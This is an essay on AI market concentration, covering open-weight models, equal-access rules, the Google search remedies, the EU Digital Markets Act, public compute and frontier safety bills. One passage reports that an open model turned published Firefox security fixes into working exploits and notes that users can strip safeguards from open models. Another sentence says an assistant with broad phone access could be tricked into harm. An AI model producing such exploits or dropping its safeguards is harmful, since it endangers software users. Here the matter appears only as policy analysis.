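Measuring the gap in months can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. GLM-5.2 matched a model from three months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 on the same tests. The four-month gap Epoch AI found was equal to 8 points on its index, the same difference as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range of about 148 to 159.

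The general figures also predate the strongest open models. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests run by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, and its API cost a third as much as Fable 5's, according to Xinhua. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for valuable work in 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. For those tasks, being a few months behind may no longer matter much.

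### Who pays for open models

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai make most of the leading open-weight models and have commercial reasons to publish them. Krywko suggests that Moonshot can spread Kimi K3 far beyond its own machines by letting other companies run it. This is especially useful to Chinese companies, which own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. Moonshot loses some sales to other hosts, but it can still charge for its own API, for agents and for help with fine-tuning. Alibaba can also earn money when customers run Qwen models on its cloud.

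Developers can learn from open-weight models as well as adapt them. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released Inkling in July 2026, with 975 billion weights and a licence that permits almost any use. The lab trained Inkling itself, but 吴 notes that it largely followed DeepSeek V3's design and used open models, including Kimi K2.5, to write some of the early training examples. A national programme in Singapore adapted Qwen to South-East Asian languages. Open weights therefore democratise development, though mostly for specialists with some money rather than the general public.

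American companies have been less consistent. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which scores 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Google publishes its small Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. Meta, once the most prominent supporter of open weights, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, as *Life After Llama* reported. On 10 August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights, which Hugging Face welcomed as a return to open weights in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta promised the same day to release a more powerful model, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

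Meta kept that promise in October with Muse Spark Open. But AiSeek reports that Meta considers it less capable than Muse Wonder, which came out the same week and is not open. Like OpenAI and Google, Meta now gives away good models but charges for better ones.

Openness that depends on such decisions can end quickly. Alibaba already offers some models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API. A developer may also stop publishing weights if it pays for training while others collect the hosting fees. Widder and colleagues describe how the makers of MongoDB, a free database, accused cloud companies of "capturing all the value", and how Amazon then sold its own version as a service. If every sponsor stopped publishing weights, the existing ones would still work, but they would fall further behind new closed models. If closed models gained another 8 points in the next eight months, an open model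 8 points behind today would be 16 behind.

Meta's retreat provides some reassurance that no single company is indispensable. Chinese developers kept publishing strong models without it, and Thinking Machines joined them before Meta returned. But four of the most important sponsors are subject to the same government, which could decide that their best models are too valuable to give away. The US government could also act. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied it for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models. Non-profit developers are not fully independent either. EleutherAI, which made GPT-Neo and Pythia, has relied on donations and computing power from companies including Google, CoreWeave and Stability AI.

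Open weights have redistributed some of the profits. Harvey pays Moonshot's competitors nothing for the model inside Tenet, and hosting companies can sell Kimi K3 without having trained it. But whoever runs the model still has to pay for chips, so chipmakers and cloud companies earn money from both open and closed models. Closed models accounted for 96% of revenue in the research that Brookings cited, which suggests that most of the money had not been redistributed, although the research predates Kimi K3.

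### Misuse and the right to decide

Someone who downloads a model can decide what that copy refuses to do, when to update it and when to retire it. But they gain no influence over what the developer trains next or, as Shevlane pointed out, over what other people do with the same files, and some of those people will be criminals.

Users can remove an open model's safeguards, as Semafor notes. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested what this could mean for Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

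Widder and colleagues ask why downloading a model should be more dangerous than renting an equally powerful one from Microsoft or Google. The reason is that Microsoft and Google can cut off a customer they catch misusing a model. They will not catch everyone, and closed models have been misused too, but a developer that has published weights cannot cut off anyone who has downloaded them. Open models also help defenders, who can use them to find flaws in their own software without waiting for Anthropic to add them to an access list.

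The delay before open models catch up gives defenders some time. If open models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a hospital has about that long to repair the flaws that the best closed models can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too. Most hospitals will need longer. They also had no part in Z.ai's decision to publish its model, which the company could make alone and cannot reverse. Anthropic likewise chose the first users of Mythos Preview alone, though it could add hospitals later.

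## Rules and public investments meant to spread control

Governments, courts and researchers have proposed ways to limit the power of AI companies or to give more people the means to build AI. Most address only one bottleneck. For example, a rule that helps a start-up rent a model does not change who owns the chips.

### Equal treatment for API customers

A firm that rents a model may also compete with its supplier. After Anthropic cut off Windsurf, Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a sample law against "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers of a model provider. The law covers prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to model versions. It counts the provider's own applications as customers, so if Anthropic gave its coding tool a faster version of Claude, it would have to offer competing tools the same version on comparable terms. Anthropic could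 still charge everyone more for faster service.

The draft would ban providers outright from charging customers for also using a competitor's model, and from using confidential information about a customer's app to compete with it. Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

English courts imposed a similar duty on innkeepers from at least the fourteenth century. Congress imposed one on railways in 1887, after railways had given favoured shippers secret discounts. It did the same for telephone companies in 1934, in a law that Ramzanali and Rajan used as a model for their main clause. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that AI models are now essential infrastructure in the same way.

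These precedents also show how much such rules depend on enforcement. The commission that Congress created in 1887 had little power over railway rates until Congress strengthened it in 1906. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the latest American rules on equal treatment of internet traffic because the regulator lacked the authority to make them. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore prefer an act of Congress to a regulator's rule, but their draft leaves open who would enforce it.

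The comparison with railways is imperfect because many farmers in 1887 could reach only one line, while a software firm can choose between several model providers. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a temporary lead can do harm. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another dominates for a few months after a major release. A start-up that cannot use the best model during those months may lose its customers for good. That is plausible for coding tools, whose users switch products readily, but less plausible for a planning-records assistant that works about as well on last year's model.

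Safety is a harder problem for the rule. The draft lets providers refuse sanctioned organisations, prevent fraud and respond to security incidents. It is less clear whether the draft would have let Anthropic limit Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations of its choice. A security company that Anthropic left out could argue that it was in the same position as CrowdStrike, which got access. Anthropic would then have to show that its criteria were reasonable. That would be a useful check on its power, but a legal dispute could easily outlast the chosen organisations' head start.

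Scarce computing power causes a similar difficulty. The draft forbids a provider from favouring its own apps or its partners when capacity runs short. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a cloud company had pushed a start-up down the queue for leading chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with. But a rule for model providers would not cover discrimination by a cloud company. A lab could also comply with the rule while slowing service equally for every customer to free chips for training.

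A lab that must treat competing apps as well as its own also has less incentive to invest in a better model, because it gains less from building one. It might even keep its best model off its API, since nothing in the draft obliges a company to sell a model that it doesn't offer to anyone. Most labs would lose a lot of revenue this way, as about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. But a lab that expected to earn more from its own applications might well do it.

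Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but that depends on what "similarly situated" means. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same position as an independent one, and the draft does not settle the point.

### The Google search remedies

A new search engine needs a way to reach users and data on what people search for and click. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly by denying competitors both. Google paid browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the only default search engine. These contracts covered about half of all American searches, and by 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for distribution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

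The remedies Mehta announced in September 2025 bar Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app (US Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*). The ban lasts six years (MediaPost, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). Google can still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to choose a different default every year.

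Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index data, along with some data on how people use its results. For five years it must supply them with finished search results and text advertisements. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls each year to push competitors to build their own systems. AI companies qualify if they plan to compete in search, because Mehta did not want Google to repeat with chatbots what it had done with search engines.

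The judge rejected the government's two most drastic requests. He found the link between Google's illegal contracts and its monopoly too weak to justify making it sell Chrome. He also refused to ban Google from paying for default positions, because losing the money could hurt browser and phone companies. He accepted that partners would probably stay with Google because it could pay the most, but thought AI companies were better placed financially to compete than existing search engines were.

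There is some reason to doubt this, because Google's payments in 2021 were about twice the revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. But an AI company does not have to win every default at once, and ChatGPT reached about 1.2 billion weekly users without being the default on any major phone system.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won its browser contracts by offering a better product and that the order to share data is unlawful. The government no longer seeks to make Google sell Chrome but still wants to ban it from paying to be the default search engine. State officials say that without the ban Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to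 Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The case shows how slowly this kind of remedy works. In May 2026, 21 months after the ruling, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing order, partly because it was still months from taking effect (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google has since accused officials of demanding more than he ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

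### Android and search data under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes ongoing duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. The European Commission can specify what a gatekeeper must do without first proving that the company broke the law. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, supports applying this power to AI because American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's dominance of search, largely without success.

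On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued two binding decisions, described in its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). One concerns Android, which runs on about 60% of European phones. Google's Gemini can be activated by a spoken phrase, read the screen and work inside other apps, but assistants that users install themselves mostly cannot.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a guide to the Android decision, lists 11 features that Google must open to competing assistants free of charge. For example, a user could ask Claude to read a shopping list in one app and order the items through a supermarket's app in the background. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once. If Google adds functions to any of these features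 for Gemini, it must give them to competitors at the same time.

An assistant with this much access could do a lot of damage if it were malicious or easy to trick. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published before the final decision by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, accused the EU of "regulating AI into insecurity". The Commission responded by letting Google require certification for five of the most sensitive features, with independent assessors taking part. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this restores some of the discretion an earlier draft had taken from Google. Both criticisms have some force, because stricter certification gives Google more chances to delay a competitor. A four-week limit on each assessment should prevent the worst delays.

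The second decision requires Google to start sharing search data in January 2027. Google's earlier offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, so hardly anyone accepted it. According to the European Commission's companion guide on search data, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the new terms also cover chatbots that search the web. Their providers pay roughly what it costs Google to share the data, plus a reasonable return, and can use the data for up to five years.

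To protect users' privacy, Google must remove names, account details and exact times. It must also put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, and leave out very long queries and those with rare words. Leaving out these queries makes the data less useful where small search engines need it most, since extra data helped most with rare queries in the Cliqz experiment. The loss may be moderate because unusual combinations of common words can still be included, but nobody can measure it until competitors have the data.

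The conditions also limit who benefits. A search engine needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million, so a new start-up with €10 million would have to wait. Nobody may use the data to train general-purpose models, so the decision helps chatbots look up information but does little to help anyone build a frontier model.

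The Commission has been more cautious about AI models themselves. In its April 2026 review of the Act, it decided not to add generative AI to the list of services the Act covers, according to Tech Policy Press. It is more willing to act on the cloud companies, and in June it announced its preliminary position that AWS and Azure should become gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Gatekeeper status could make it easier for customers to switch clouds. Amazon replied that the rules could make Europe less competitive, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked Google's growing cloud and AI business, TechSpot reported. The Next Web expected a final decision by the end of 2026 (*The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*).

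### Splitting the layers

Equal-access rules leave a company with a reason to cheat, and a regulator has to catch it. Structural separation removes that reason by forbidding a company in one layer of the supply chain from operating in another. Under such a rule, Google could sell cloud computing or develop Gemini, but not both. The US Congress did something similar in 1906 when it largely barred railways from carrying goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could deny wagons to other mines.

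In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose several tools for governing AI, including separation, equal-access rules and public alternatives. They argue that lawsuits come too late and deal with one company at a time, while rules set in advance can shape the whole market. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. Models improve every few months, but the layers beneath them and the companies that dominate those layers have changed much less.

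Separation would deal directly with the conflict of interest between Anthropic and its cloud suppliers. It would also end a useful arrangement in which Google designs its TPUs partly by learning what its own models need. A separated Google might make worse chips, which would strengthen Nvidia, because TPUs are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's chips. If the rule also banned shareholdings, labs that rely on cloud companies for investment would have to find the money elsewhere.

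Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US federal agencies have lost all three of their attempts in court to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Separation in AI would therefore almost certainly need a new law.

### Public computing

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that competition law is not enough without public research capacity, because researchers need computing power to check the companies' claims. Several governments now provide researchers with some computing power.

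A US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource. That total is less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in an average month. The government started a pilot in January 2024 by combining time on existing public supercomputers with contributions from companies.

The EU has selected 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and businesses supercomputer time and technical help. Their largest machine is JUPITER, in Germany. In February 2025 the Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, to be built with private investors. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has a public supercomputer, Alps.

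The size of the model these machines could train depends on how many calculations they can perform. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision commonly used in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that. Over 90 days, each chip would therefore perform about 3 × 10²¹ calculations. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, so that total is a convenient unit for comparison.

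| Public resource | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI in December 2025 | Most it could train in 90 days, in Llama 3.1 405Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot at launch | About 5,000 (unofficial estimate) | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| Alps | About 10,750 | 0.6% | 0.9 |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 1.4% | 2 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000–250,000 | 6–14% | 8–20 |

The range for the gigafactory depends on whether its chips match the H100 or Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, which are about two and a half times as fast. The last column assumes that one project gets every chip for three months. In practice, hundreds of projects share these machines, and the American pilot's chips are spread across several sites, so the pilot could not use them all for one training run. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so even a gigafactory would soon be small by comparison.

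In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on the public supercomputer Alps. They published its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so the run required 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a sixth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed.

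Apertus was well behind the frontier, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, took a similar number of calculations to train. It uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so the same sum gives 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴. Alps could have handled Kimi K2.5's main training run. The Swiss team probably lacked Moonshot's experience, its many earlier experiments and its heavy investment in further training. The public sector cannot get those just by buying chips. But a government willing to hire a strong team and give it most of one large machine could get much closer to the frontier than the table suggests.

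Public machines reduce dependence on cloud companies more than on chipmakers. A government that owns a supercomputer does not need to rent from Amazon, but JUPITER and Alps both run on Nvidia chips made by TSMC. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, uses AMD chips, which TSMC also makes. The US government can restrict exports of all these chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including Switzerland, could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect.

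The American pilot is more dependent on large companies, because firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia supply some of its cloud credits, equipment and software. The AI Now Institute warned in 2021 that a national resource built on large companies' clouds would extend their control in the name of democratising AI. A university that can finally run its experiment will probably accept this dependence. But the warning matters for anyone who wants to study those companies, since they can decide not to renew their donations.

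### Public input and public ownership

A public supercomputer lets more people build AI but gives them no say over the models that most people use. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write a model's rules. Anthropic trained its own model, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff had chosen. About 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population, proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

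The organisers removed duplicates, kept the statements with broad support and turned them into a constitution. About half of it matched Anthropic's own. They then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

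This shows that a company can turn public preferences into training without making a model less capable. But the exercise did not transfer any power, because Anthropic designed the process, edited the results and decided what to do with them. When it released Claude 3 the next year, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, comparing the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its rules for how models should behave. It adopted some of the changes they favoured and rejected others. Either exercise could democratise governance only if the company were bound to the outcome, by its own commitment or by law.

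Ownership might provide a firmer claim. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest public options, which are services that a government runs alongside private ones, and cooperatives, which belong to their users. A cooperative of 100 firms the size of the planning-records company could buy the 13 chips needed to hold a model with a trillion weights for about $390,000, or $3,900 per firm, plus electricity and staff. The firms would decide together which open-weight model to run and when to replace it, but they would still rely on Moonshot or Meta to publish the next one.

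Public shareholdings can bring in money without giving the public control. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise, but the government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in a frontier lab would spread some of its profits to the public, but not control over its decisions. A stake with independent voting power would give officials more influence, but also a financial reason to regulate the lab leniently.

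### Safety rules and the charge of regulatory capture

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government a formal role in decisions about frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of these plans. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

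| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

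A regulator with published duties would improve on June's order against Anthropic. It would also give the Commerce Department much more power, and voters could influence how the department used it only through Congress and the president.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would require a lab to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, in this case by making it harder for newcomers to compete.

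The economics behind the charge are sound. Complying with safety rules is partly a fixed cost, like training. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so the rules would add 0.05% to that. A start-up with a budget of $100 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance.

Europe's privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can increase market concentration. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites as the law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted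 in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its fullest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Apertus and Kimi K2.5 each needed less than a tenth of that for their main training. This is reassuring for challengers but raises a safety concern, since a model can come close to the frontier and stay far below the threshold. If lawmakers lower the threshold to cover such models, they will also regulate the companies most likely to compete with Anthropic.

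Amodei's waiting period does not fit Sacks's charge very well. It would fall first on the lab with the strongest model, often Anthropic. Open-weight developers were about four months behind in early 2026, so a delay of two or three months could erase much of the leader's advantage if followers did not have to wait too. Anthropic may still expect to gain from the plan as a whole, but a company that only wanted to keep competitors out probably would not propose a rule that slowed itself down first.

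Sacks's argument about the power to block training is stronger. A large lab can survive a blocked run because it has other products to sell, whereas a start-up may have spent everything on that one model. Large labs also have the staff to argue with a regulator and the experts a regulator would want to hire. However much they spent, open-weight developers could not comply with a law that required them to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release.
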